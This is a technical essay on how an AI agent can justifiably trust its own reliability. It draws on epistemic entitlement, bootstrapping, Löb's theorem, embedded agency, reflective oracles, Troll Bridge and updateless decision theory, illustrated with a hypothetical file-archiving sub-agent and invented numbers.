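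The version that suits the archive routine concerns the presuppositions of an inquiry. Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. You have presupposed that your eyes and memory were working and that no books were popping in and out of existence. If you had doubted any of this beforehand, you would have had to doubt that the count was worth doing. According to Wright, you are entitled to a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

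1. You have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

Having your eyes tested still requires you to use them to read the optician's report, and pointing to their good record relies on your earlier observations and your memory of them. Wright compares inquiry to riding a bicycle, where you take a small risk on the steering and the road surface every time. If you insisted on checking everything first, you could never find anything out.

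He also argues that an entitlement has to be a right to *trust* the presupposition, not just to act as if it were true. Someone with no opinion about whether his eyes and ears were working could put on a coat in case it was snowing, but he could not rationally conclude from what he saw and heard that it was snowing.

The second condition is supposed to keep out superstition. Wright imagines someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket races by rolling dice for each horse. This project presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but we can check the predictions against the results, and our means of checking are more secure than the dice. The dice-roller therefore has no entitlement to trust the dice.

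A sub-agent has a weaker case than a person for accepting its own reliability without proof. Nobody can test all of human perception at once from outside it, but the manager can test the routine by running its program on a different processor and comparing the results. If the routine can ask for this test, its reliability is more like that of the dice than that of human eyesight. Wright's second condition then covers only the faculties that the routine needs to ask for the test and read the answer.

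Löb's theorem sets another limit. Wright says that accepting a statement partly means being ready to accept its consequences. If the routine accepts that its whole present system is sound, the consequences include every statement and its negation. That is sufficient reason to believe that the soundness claim is false, so the claim fails Wright's first condition. Trusting a processor or an earlier sound system has no such consequence.

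Wright considers two other kinds of entitlement. One comes from Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only possible food is a strange fruit. He has no evidence that it is edible, but he should eat it, because if it is poisonous he will be no worse off than if he starves. Reichenbach thought we should rely on induction for a similar reason, since no other method will do better if induction fails. The archive routine can't use this argument, because if it doubts a verdict, it can keep the original and lose only a little disk space.

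The other kind covers whatever must be true for anyone to make a sound decision, provided there is no evidence against it. Wright includes enough self-knowledge to identify the wishes and aims that bear on the choice. This would support the standard model's assumption that an agent knows what it wants, but it would not show how often the routine's verdicts are true.

Other philosophers defend self-trust more directly. Richard Foley (2001) argues that we have to place some faith in our own faculties and opinions, since any defence of them would use them. Linda Zagzebski (2012) compares trusting her faculties to trusting her car. The obvious objection is that self-trust would license any belief, however foolish. Foley answers that a responsible thinker also examines her opinions critically, and Zagzebski answers that she must be conscientious. Careful thought can often correct prejudice and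 haste, but it helps much less when the faculties it relies on are faulty.

### Circularity and bootstrapping

The routine might try to gather evidence of its reliability instead of taking it on faith. It judges a hundred copies, inspects each one again to check the verdict, finds that all hundred verdicts were right, and concludes that it is reliable.

In a 1986 paper, William Alston called arguments like this *epistemically circular*. The routine has to rely on its own inspections to get the premises, whereas in an ordinary circular argument the conclusion is one of the premises. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source really was reliable. But a badly broken routine could go through the same argument and also give itself a perfect score, so a routine can't use a perfect record of this kind to determine whether it is reliable.

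Jonathan Vogel sharpened the problem in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows without knowing whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After a month of this, without ever checking the tank, she infers that the gauge is very reliable. This reasoning is called *bootstrapping*, and almost everyone agrees that it is worthless. Vogel used it against the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. On that theory, if the gauge happens to work, every step of Roxanne's reasoning seems to give her knowledge. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same difficulty affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable.

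One reply is that Roxanne needs some right to trust the gauge before she can learn anything from it. This stops the bootstrapping at the first step but brings back the regress. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, says perception itself then seems to involve a hopeless circle, and suggests entitlement as the way out.

Another reply is that Roxanne can keep her beliefs about the tank, but they aren't evidence that the gauge is reliable. *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* (Wright 2012) draws the distinction behind this reply. Even if we can know everything that follows from what we know, we may not have come to know it by deducing it. Fred Dretske's standard example is a zoo visitor who sees striped animals and believes they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. But painted mules would look the same, so seeing the stripes gives the visitor no evidence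 that the animals aren't painted mules. Similarly, "the gauge reads full, and the tank is full" implies that the gauge was right, but reading the gauge doesn't test whether it was.

Entitlement makes this distinction harder to do without. According to *On Epistemic Alchemy*, Wright's proposal seems to let mere entitlement turn too easily into justified belief. Suppose the archive routine trusts its checking without evidence, and this trust makes it justified in believing that a copy is good. From that belief and its own verdict, it deduces that its checking worked. It would then have turned its initial trust into a justified belief without looking at anything new. If Wright's distinction holds, the deduction adds no support, and the routine is still relying on trust.

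Wright also worried about the opposite problem, that the weakness of the trust might spread to everything that rests on it. If the routine merely trusts that its checking works, perhaps it also merely trusts that this copy is good. In 2004 he answered that the routine's claim to *know* that the copy is good rests on trust, but that the routine does know this if its checking works. This seems the right way to think about the archive, since the safety of the files depends on how well the routine works and not on what it can claim.

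Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, show that the worry comes back when we use probabilities. They rely on a short proof by Roger White, which is easiest to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes the routine say "good" about every copy. A healthy routine is never wrong, and 80% of copies are good. The routine now says "good":

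1. The chance of hearing "good" was 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.82.
2. The fault was certain to produce it, so the chance of the fault is now 0.1 / 0.82, or about 12.2%. The verdict has made the fault slightly *more* likely.
3. The chance that the routine is healthy and the copy is good is 0.72 / 0.82, or about 87.8%. This is less than the 90% confidence in its health that we started with.

The same thing happens whenever a fault would certainly produce the evidence and the evidence was not already certain to appear. Once the evidence appears, any conclusion that requires the fault to be absent is less probable than the fault's absence was beforehand.

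One of Moretti and Wright's replies is that an entitlement lets us treat the presupposition as certain. The chance of the fault is then 0, and the proof fails because it needs that chance to be above 0. A critic will object that these probabilities were supposed to measure evidence, and we have no evidence for the presupposition. Moretti and Wright answer that the probabilities should measure every kind of warrant, including entitlement. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* (2016), however, argues that the most stable version of Wright's view leaves him with no reply to the strongest form of the worry.

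Certainty might be a reasonable response to the possibility that a demon is faking the entire material world. But a routine that runs on real hardware would make a bad mistake if it were certain of its own reliability, because no evidence could then raise the probability it assigns to being unreliable above 0. Even if it failed test after test, it would have to conclude that the tests were wrong.

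Moretti and Wright also discuss ways of measuring risk without probabilities. On Duncan Pritchard's account, a danger is serious if the world would need to change only a little for it to happen. If there is a material world, a world without one is very different from ours, so trusting that there is one is not risky on this measure. But a world in which the archive runs on a bad core is very similar to ours, since bad cores turn up in ordinary data centres.

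### Believing without claiming to know

Ahrenbach offers a more modest position, in which an agent holds beliefs without believing that they all amount to knowledge. His "Löb-safe" logics keep three ordinary principles: an agent knows only what is true, believes whatever it knows, and never believes both a statement and its negation. They differ from the usual logics in what an agent must believe about its own beliefs.

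Write Bp for "the agent believes p" and Kp for "the agent knows p". A confident agent might follow the principle

Bp → BKp

so that it believes it knows everything it believes. Ahrenbach calls this *Overconfident Belief* and rejects it. Knowing something implies believing it, so an agent that believes it knows p also believes that it believes p. The agent therefore notices all its own beliefs, which is the last condition that Löb's theorem needs, and it ends up believing a contradiction, as in the usual logic of belief.

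In place of that principle, Ahrenbach puts *Reasonable Belief*:

Bp → ¬B¬Kp

The agent believes p only if it does not believe that it fails to know p. After judging a copy good, the archive routine must avoid believing that it doesn't know the copy is good, but it doesn't have to believe that it does know. In a second, weaker version, it only has to avoid *knowing* that it doesn't know. Both versions are close to Wright's first condition, since they require an absence of reasons for doubt but no assurance.

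Ahrenbach shows that these logics avoid Löb's theorem, but the half that deals with knowledge has another problem. Let M be the self-referential sentence "I do not know M". An argument that goes back to Richard Montague and David Kaplan in the early 1960s then applies:

1. If the agent knew M, M would be true, because whatever it knows is true. But M says that the agent does not know M. So the agent does not know M.
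2. That is exactly what M says, so M is true.
3. The logic has now proved M. One of its rules is that the agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent knows M. This contradicts step 1.

The argument doesn't use the condition that Ahrenbach removed, so if his agents can think about M, he also has to give up either that rule or the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Weaver left out the corresponding principle for assertibility, that whatever is assertible is true.

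This argument does not refute Ahrenbach's treatment of belief, which never assumes that beliefs are true. The treatment may still fit people better than programs, because people often fail to notice what they believe, while a routine that logs every verdict and reads the log would almost certainly detect its own beliefs.

### What a test is worth

In practice, a sub-agent rarely has to choose between trusting itself completely and not at all. It has an estimate of its reliability and needs to know whether a check should change what it does. The numbers in this example are invented.

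Suppose that acting on a right verdict gains 10, acting on a wrong one loses 50, and keeping the original gains nothing. If a verdict is true with probability *r*, acting on it is worth

10*r* − 50(1 − *r*) = 60*r* − 50

on average. This is positive only if *r* is above 50/60, or 83.3%. A routine that is 90% reliable gains 4 per verdict by acting, and one that is 80% reliable loses 2.

The routine has a 10% chance of being faulty. A healthy routine is right 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time, so the routine's overall reliability is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%. This is just too low, so the routine should keep the originals.

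Now it runs a check. Healthy routines always pass, whichever check they take. Faulty routines pass a self-check 95% of the time, because the fault that spoils their verdicts usually spoils the check as well. They pass an outside test, which the manager runs on a different machine, only 20% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a fault after passing the self-check is

(0.1 · 0.95) / (0.1 · 0.95 + 0.9 · 1) = 9.5%

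and the same calculation with 0.2 in place of 0.95 gives 2.2% for the outside test.

| Check passed | Chance of a fault | Reliability | Average value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 82.0% | −0.8 |
| Self-check | 9.5% | 82.4% | −0.6 |
| Outside test | 2.2% | 88.3% | +3.0 |

Passing the self-check hardly changes anything, so the routine should still keep the originals, whereas passing the outside test makes it worth acting. Failing the self-check is useful evidence because it means the routine certainly has a fault, but a failure occurs only once in 200 runs. If the results of repeated self-checks were independent, passing 32 of them would provide as much evidence as passing one outside test. They probably won't be independent, since the core that encrypted files wrongly and then decrypted them with the same error would have passed every time.

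### Reading the result with the same faculties

The manager runs the outside test and sends the result to the routine. The routine must read it on the same processor that the test was meant to examine. If that processor is faulty, the routine might read "fail" as "pass".

How much misreading matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a faulty routine misreads half of the "fail" messages and reads every "pass" correctly. It then reads "pass" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6, instead of 0.2. A routine that reads "pass" should put the chance of a fault at 0.06 / 0.96, or about 6.3%. Its reliability is then 85%, and acting is still worth 1 per verdict. If a faulty routine always read "pass", the chance of a fault would stay at 10% after a "pass". Acting on a "pass" is worthwhile as long as a faulty routine would misread fewer than about 77% of the "fail" messages.

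So outside evidence can help a sub-agent that must read it with its own faculties, provided that the fault would not also corrupt the reading in nearly every case. But the routine has to get the 50% or the 77% from somewhere, and it can't measure how often it misreads messages by reading more of them, so it has to take something on faith.

The manager can avoid this difficulty by testing each routine before switching it on and discarding those that fail. Then only 2.2% of the routines it runs have the fault, whatever they believe about themselves. If every decision were the same, the manager could work out the best policy in advance and give the routine only the rule "delete the original when you judge the copy good".

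Telling the routine how reliable it is becomes useful when the decisions vary. Suppose it comes across legal records whose loss would count as −100 instead of −50. Deleting them would now require a reliability of 100/110, or 90.9%. A routine that has accepted the manager's figure of 88.3% can work out that deleting these originals would lose about 2.9 per verdict on average and that it should keep them, whereas a routine that has only the rule would delete them.

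The routine uses this figure without proof, but the manager has evidence for it. That evidence only covers the routine as it was on the day of the test, so if a core goes bad a year later, the routine will go on using 88.3% until the manager tests it again.

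## Agents that are part of the world and can malfunction

A core failure is an event in the world, like a flood in the building where the archive keeps its disks. If the routine kept an up-to-date model of its own processor, it might notice the fault before the manager's next test. But an embedded agent like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is part of her world and too small to hold a full model of it.

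### How much of itself an agent can model

An agent that is a program can store a complete model of its own text and still have room for other things. A quine shows that a program can contain its own text, and the text of a one-megabyte program fills only a thousandth of a one-gigabyte memory.

The argument works better for the agent's complete state, which is the value of every bit in its memory. A memory of a billion bits can be in 2^1,000,000,000 states, and no code can tell all of them apart using fewer than a billion bits. The routine could describe an unusually orderly state in fewer bits, such as one in which most of the memory is blank, but it can't rely on the memory being in one. Its model of the agent's state therefore has to leave things out, and a flipped bit may be one of them.

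Even with a complete model of its program, the routine could not always work out what it is about to do. If it simulates its whole run step by step, and that run takes T steps, the simulation also takes at least T steps. The routine then needs at least one more step to give its answer, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. Some programs can use a shortcut. For example, if every branch of a program ends in "keep the original", the program can read this off its own text. But no shortcut works for every program, since some, like those with the chicken rule, do the opposite of whatever they predict.

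An agent that knows its program may still have to treat its own future behaviour as uncertain and learn about it from experience, as it learns about the weather.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own list of worlds

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, starts with a list of possible worlds, gives more weight to those that a short program can describe, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the true world is on the list with any positive weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*, the learner's predictions almost certainly converge to the right probabilities. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, add that the total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the true world's starting weight. The limit on error for a starting weight of one in a million is therefore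 only twice the limit for one in a thousand.

The guarantee fails if the true world isn't on AIXI's list, and the list leaves out every world that contains an AIXI. It includes only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. AIXI's weighted average of these worlds can be approximated in the same way, but its choices can't. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and a program comparing estimates that are still changing can't rule out that a lower one will overtake the highest. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any world on its list.

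This does no harm as long as AIXI is outside the world and treats its actions as inputs to that world. But then it can't learn that something in the world might overwrite its program. It also loses its guarantee when it meets another AIXI.

Adding the missing agents to the list doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player works out her best policy, which isn't on the second player's list, so he adds it. This changes his beliefs and may change his best policy to one that isn't on her list. When she adds that policy, her best policy may change in turn. The players need lists that already contain the best policies for players who use those lists.

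### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to break the loop in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *q*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Questions like this look as though they must lead to contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite:

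- If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the right answer was "no".
- If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so the right answer was "yes".

The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly *q*. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can meet these requirements for all programs at once.

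The contrary program can now correctly predict that it outputs 1 half the time, but it can't predict its next output. Similarly, an accurate estimate of an agent's own reliability gives the share of its verdicts that are right but doesn't identify the wrong ones.

If AIXI and every world on its list can consult the oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than those worlds, and the list includes worlds containing other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this *reflective AIXI* an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They cite a 2016 result that a program can approximate one of these oracles, with answers that eventually settle. Reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that gets better the longer it runs, which no one has shown for the original AIXI. Its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited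 computing power. An agent that can already calculate whatever it needs has little use for a faster processor or a sub-agent, so it isn't clear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct fix, an agent they call *joint AIXI*, which treats its actions and observations as one sequence and tries to predict all of it. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had analysed it in detail.

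They test joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible worlds, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the world sends the same digit back. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. The original AIXI would learn the rule because it doesn't try to explain where the actions come from.

The failure is less serious than it sounds. The universal prior gives some probability to the sequence stopping. If we rescale the probabilities for the next digit to add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic world on the original list, whatever the agent does. Nobody knows whether something similar holds for worlds that involve chance. The troublesome sequences are also uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that joint AIXI can fail if an adversary picks its actions, but they don't know whether it would ever produce such a sequence when it picks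 its own.

Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents predict both parts. Each agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, which include the agent's own behaviour as well as everything outside it. The agent's actions can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent that thinks of its choice as separate from the world defects, while an embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to choose as it does.

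The paper proves that if such agents have a grain of truth, each ends up with a policy that is approximately the best one according to its own beliefs. It supplies the grain of truth with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which it proves exists. This inductor is a predictor that can consider universes containing programs that use the same predictor. Like AIXI, these agents are theoretical ideals that can't be run on an ordinary computer.

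One of the paper's smaller assumptions is more relevant to self-trust. The agent works out what an action would lead to by conditioning on it, so it has to divide zero by zero if it is certain that it won't take the action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent must give every possible history of actions and observations some positive probability. They note that this is easy to arrange, since the list only needs to contain one universe in which everything happens at random.

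This makes the calculation possible, but the answer may be worthless. Suppose that every other universe on the list rules out some action. When the agent conditions on taking that action, only the random universe is left, where rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever anyone does, so the agent values the action at 1/2. If its usual action yields 0.6, it will never find out that the other one yields 0.9. A richer list would change the agent's estimate, but the estimate would still come from the prior and not from anything the agent had seen.

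### Does doubt about the hardware help?

People often object that the five-and-ten problem could never happen to a real machine. They argue that no real agent can be certain of both its code and its hardware, so it would always give some probability to taking the $10 and could therefore compare the two notes.

This doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs much, because the spurious proof is about what the program outputs, and doubts about the processor don't make it invalid. The objection is stronger against an agent that works with probabilities. The commenter Gurkenglas developed it in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*.

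In his proposal, the agent chooses a probability of taking the $10 note instead of choosing a note directly. The probability may be tiny but is never 0 or 1. The agent looks for a proof that its average payoff is a particular linear function of that probability, and picks the best probability. Suppose it found the spurious proof that the $5 note yields 5 and the $10 note yields 0. It would take the $10 with some tiny probability ε. According to the proof, its average payoff would be 5(1 − ε) + 0 · ε = 5 − 5ε. But the $10 note really pays 10, so the average would be 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof would make it false, so the argument from Löb's theorem, which requires that acting on the proof make it true, doesn't work here.

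Garrabrant answered that the agent actually takes the $10 from time to time, which is called *exploration*, rather than just being slightly uncertain. He said uncertainty without exploration would be worse because the agent would have no justification for being uncertain. But exploration is risky, since an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as switching itself off. The agent could explore only in simulations and learn from those, but this works only if the rest of the world doesn't also respond to what the agent does in the simulations, as somebody predicting the agent might.

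Gurkenglas then suggested making ε smaller than every positive number, so that the exploration never happens and serves only to prevent 0/0. Before acting, the agent would inspect a bit that it treats as having a chance ε of flipping, although its programmer has fixed the bit permanently. Garrabrant replied that this gives the agent a ready-made answer to what would happen if something outside it changed its action. A theory of choice is supposed to explain how the agent could work that out. The agent also depends on a false belief about its own hardware, which it must take on faith without examining the bit too closely.

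He also questioned the assumption that payoffs are linear. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies against Omega, an opponent that can predict the agent's probabilities but not its choice. The agent wins if both show the same side. Omega shows heads if the agent's probability of heads, *p*, is below 1/2, and tails otherwise. If *p* is 0.3, Omega shows heads and the agent wins 30% of the time. If *p* is 0.8, Omega shows tails and the agent wins 20% of the time. As *p* increases, the agent's chance of winning rises to 1/2 and then falls, so it is not linear in *p*. Gurkenglas replied that each value of *p* could count as a separate action. That gives the right answer, but as Garrabrant said, the agent needs some way to discover that it faces this kind of problem.

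The twin from earlier, whose choice the agent must match to get anything, raises another difficulty. Let *p* now be the agent's probability of taking the $10. The agent can prove that they will match, so its payoff should be 5 + 5*p*. But it can also prove by a Löbian argument that the twin takes the $5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5*p*. The agent was careful never to be certain of its own action, but its proof about the twin introduces that certainty anyway.

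Gurkenglas's last reply was that both machines have the special bit, so the agent can't prove that they will match. It can prove only that they match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This blocks the argument only because neither agent may use the fact that the bits are fixed.

### When only a broken agent would do it

Real hardware supplies some randomness, since cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in memory. To see whether this is enough, take the archive routine that is 90% reliable and would gain 4 on average by acting on its verdicts. Suppose it starts by believing that deletion is a bad idea, so it keeps everything. About once in a billion verdicts, a cosmic ray makes it delete a file anyway. The same damage usually affects the verdict, so only 80% of these deletions are right, and they lose 2 on average.

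In the routine's log, deleting a file loses 2 and keeping the original loses nothing, so the routine continues to keep originals. The log is accurate, and the routine correctly concludes that when it deletes a file, it is malfunctioning. But this means the log covers only deletions made during a malfunction, while the routine's decision should depend on what would happen if it deleted files when working properly.

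If the routine had started out deleting files, its log would have filled with healthy deletions, the average would have been close to 4, and it would have kept deleting them. So its experience supports whichever habit it began with. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general danger. Once an agent wrongly marks an action as bad, it stops taking it, which may remove the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

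Deliberate exploration solves this case. If a healthy routine deletes one file in a thousand at random, these deletions will far outnumber those caused by cosmic rays, and the log will show the gain of 4. But Garrabrant warned that taking an action to explore and taking it for a good reason can have different results.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which the outcome depends on the agent's reason for acting. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent.

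Like the agent in the 2010 essay, this one acts on the theorem with the highest payoff. If it has no reason to prefer the bridge, it takes the stream. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Peano Arithmetic can then carry out the following reasoning:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's program crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays more than −10.
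4. Peano Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. It can also follow the agent's program step by step and prove that the agent does cross. It is therefore inconsistent.
6. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10, which is P. So if P has a proof, P is true.

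By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves P. The agent finds the proof and wades through the stream. (Demski's own version supposes first that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter objected that this isn't valid in general. Starting with the supposition that P has a proof avoids the difficulty.)

A non-spurious proof leads this agent to the right choice in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent can't find one in the bridge problem. To prove that crossing yields 10, it would have to prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't.

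Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. He accepts its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on something it can't prove. But the agent ought to be unsure what would happen, and instead it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier version of the problem with the same odd feature. It tests a conjecture by Garrabrant about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. According to the conjecture, the agent would have received 0 and a formal system would have been inconsistent, although intuitively the agent would have received 10.

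A larger agent that knows Peano Arithmetic is consistent could get this sub-agent across by adding that statement to the sub-agent's axioms. The sub-agent can then prove that crossing yields 10, so it crosses, and the troll does nothing. But this works only if the troll keeps checking the old system. If he checks whatever system the sub-agent now uses, the same argument applies, and the sub-agent goes back to the stream.

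### The version with probabilities

Demski shows that an agent that weighs risks can also refuse to cross. We might expect it to do better, because if it thought there was a 1% chance that the bridge would blow up, crossing would be worth 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 10 = 9.8, far more than the 0 it would get for not crossing.

This agent gives probability 0 to anything that its logic refutes, and it follows a version of the chicken rule. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and it doesn't cross if it gives not crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility, and it doesn't cross if they are equal. This time the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

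Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it won't cross on the basis of expected utility. If it crosses anyway, it must be because it gave crossing a probability of 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays off the bridge.

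The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001. With so little to lose, a sensible gambler would cross unless she was almost certain that the bridge would blow up. The agent refuses because its proof leaves it certain that crossing would blow up the bridge.

Forcing the agent to explore doesn't help either. If it sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge. The agent then knows that it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the same proof works. By contrast, a simple learner that does no logical reasoning will cross if it starts out optimistic, because it never looks for the proof.

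Demski first gives the argument for a logically omniscient agent. He claims that the agent need only accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A reader objected that an agent with limited time can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski replied that versions of the theorem exist for limited searches, but conceded that they need extra assumptions and that a limited search might not find the right proof. He also says that a *logical inductor*, a program that learns to assign good probabilities to mathematical statements, could cross safely for a long time before it found the proof and stopped crossing. He doesn't give the proof for that case, so it is less well established than the others.

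### Is the agent right to stay off the bridge?

Several readers thought it was. One argued that if a proof-based agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved itself consistent. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. She has judged the move by what it suggests about her instead of where it leads. When questioned, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be evidence that more foolish moves will follow. But he still rejected reasoning in which the move looks foolish only because foolish moves would follow it.

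He also came to think that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning in a circle, because it has an independent reason to stay off the bridge. It never takes risks, and it can't prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent, however, is built to take calculated risks, and its only reason to think crossing is a bad risk is the Löbian proof. This seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version the stronger case against the agent's reasoning.

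Another reader accepted the agent's conclusion but thought the agent shouldn't use it to decide whether to cross. On this view, anyone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, including the larger agent watching from the bank. When the agent itself is deciding what to do, it should consider only what its crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent. But an agent often needs to know what its choice implies as well as what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box doesn't cause the money to be there, yet an agent that ignores the connection between its choice and the money leaves with only $1,000.

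A third suggestion was to stop thinking. The reader who made it said he would cross because he was generally pretty reasonable, and would then avoid considering the matter further. He was accepting his own reliability without proof, and it would get him across. Demski objected that somebody has to say when the agent should stop. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before it had thought enough for its other estimates to be any good. The reader then proposed letting the agent go back and forget a harmful line of thought. But the agent would need some reason not to repeat it, and Demski worried that the reason might reveal what it had forgotten.

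Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it can still expect 10 from the next one, even though its logic implies that crossing would yield −10. He thinks any solution must allow something like this, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will end up in the stream. But the agent must then sometimes disregard a valid proof about its own action, and it still needs a way to recognise which proofs it can safely disregard.

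## When an updateless agent has no reason to change itself

The agent at the troll's bridge goes wrong because of a proof about itself. But an agent can want to rewrite its later self even when both reason perfectly and share the same goals. In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 only if it would have. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 · (−$10) + 1/2 · $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that takes the heads into account will refuse, because paying then just costs it $10. Before the toss, the agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay.

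Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 partly to remove this conflict. An *updateless agent* judges every choice from its prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and does what it would have wanted to commit to. After heads, it pays the $10 because doing so is part of the policy worth $45. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes learning, on this view, as reacting to new information in the way your past self would have wanted.

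Agents that follow other theories can't always repair themselves by modifying themselves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a problem called Retro Blackmail, in which a researcher predicts the agent's behaviour by inspecting its original source code. An agent that follows causal decision theory could rewrite itself now to refuse all blackmail demands, but it won't, because nothing it does now can change the original code. It keeps losing money to the blackmailer, and so does any agent it would choose to become.

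### Two presses of a button

Dai's first version of the theory, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Write π\* for the agent's policy, which lists what it does after each observation. After observation *o*, it picks

π\*(*o*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

where E is the expected utility according to the prior. The rule mentions the policy it is defining, but a program can refer to its own text in the same way that a quine does.

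Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport use an example with two observations to show what can go wrong. You offer an agent a red button and a green button. After it presses one, you erase its memory of the press, tell it that this is the second time, and let it choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

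Suppose the agent, at the first press, gives probability *q* to pressing green at the second. Green is worth an expected 10*q* dollars and red 5(1 − *q*), so green is better only if *q* is above 1/3. If *q* is 1/2, the agent expects $5 from green and $2.50 from red, and presses green. If *q* is 1/5, it expects $2 from green and $4 from red, and presses red. If, at the second press, it also gives probability 1/5 to having pressed green at the first, it presses red again and ends up with $5 instead of $10.

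The first press depends on the second as the archive manager depends on its routine. The same program makes both presses, with the same goals and no faults, yet the agent can still lose half the money by distrusting itself. Pressing red also confirms its low opinion of itself. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a similar pattern, treating an agent's successive selves as players in a game who keep punishing each other, and none can gain by stopping alone.

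The distrustful agent would choose to rewrite itself if it could. By pressing green now and fixing its second press as green, it would get $10, compared with the $4 it expects from red. So UDT 1.0 does not always tile.

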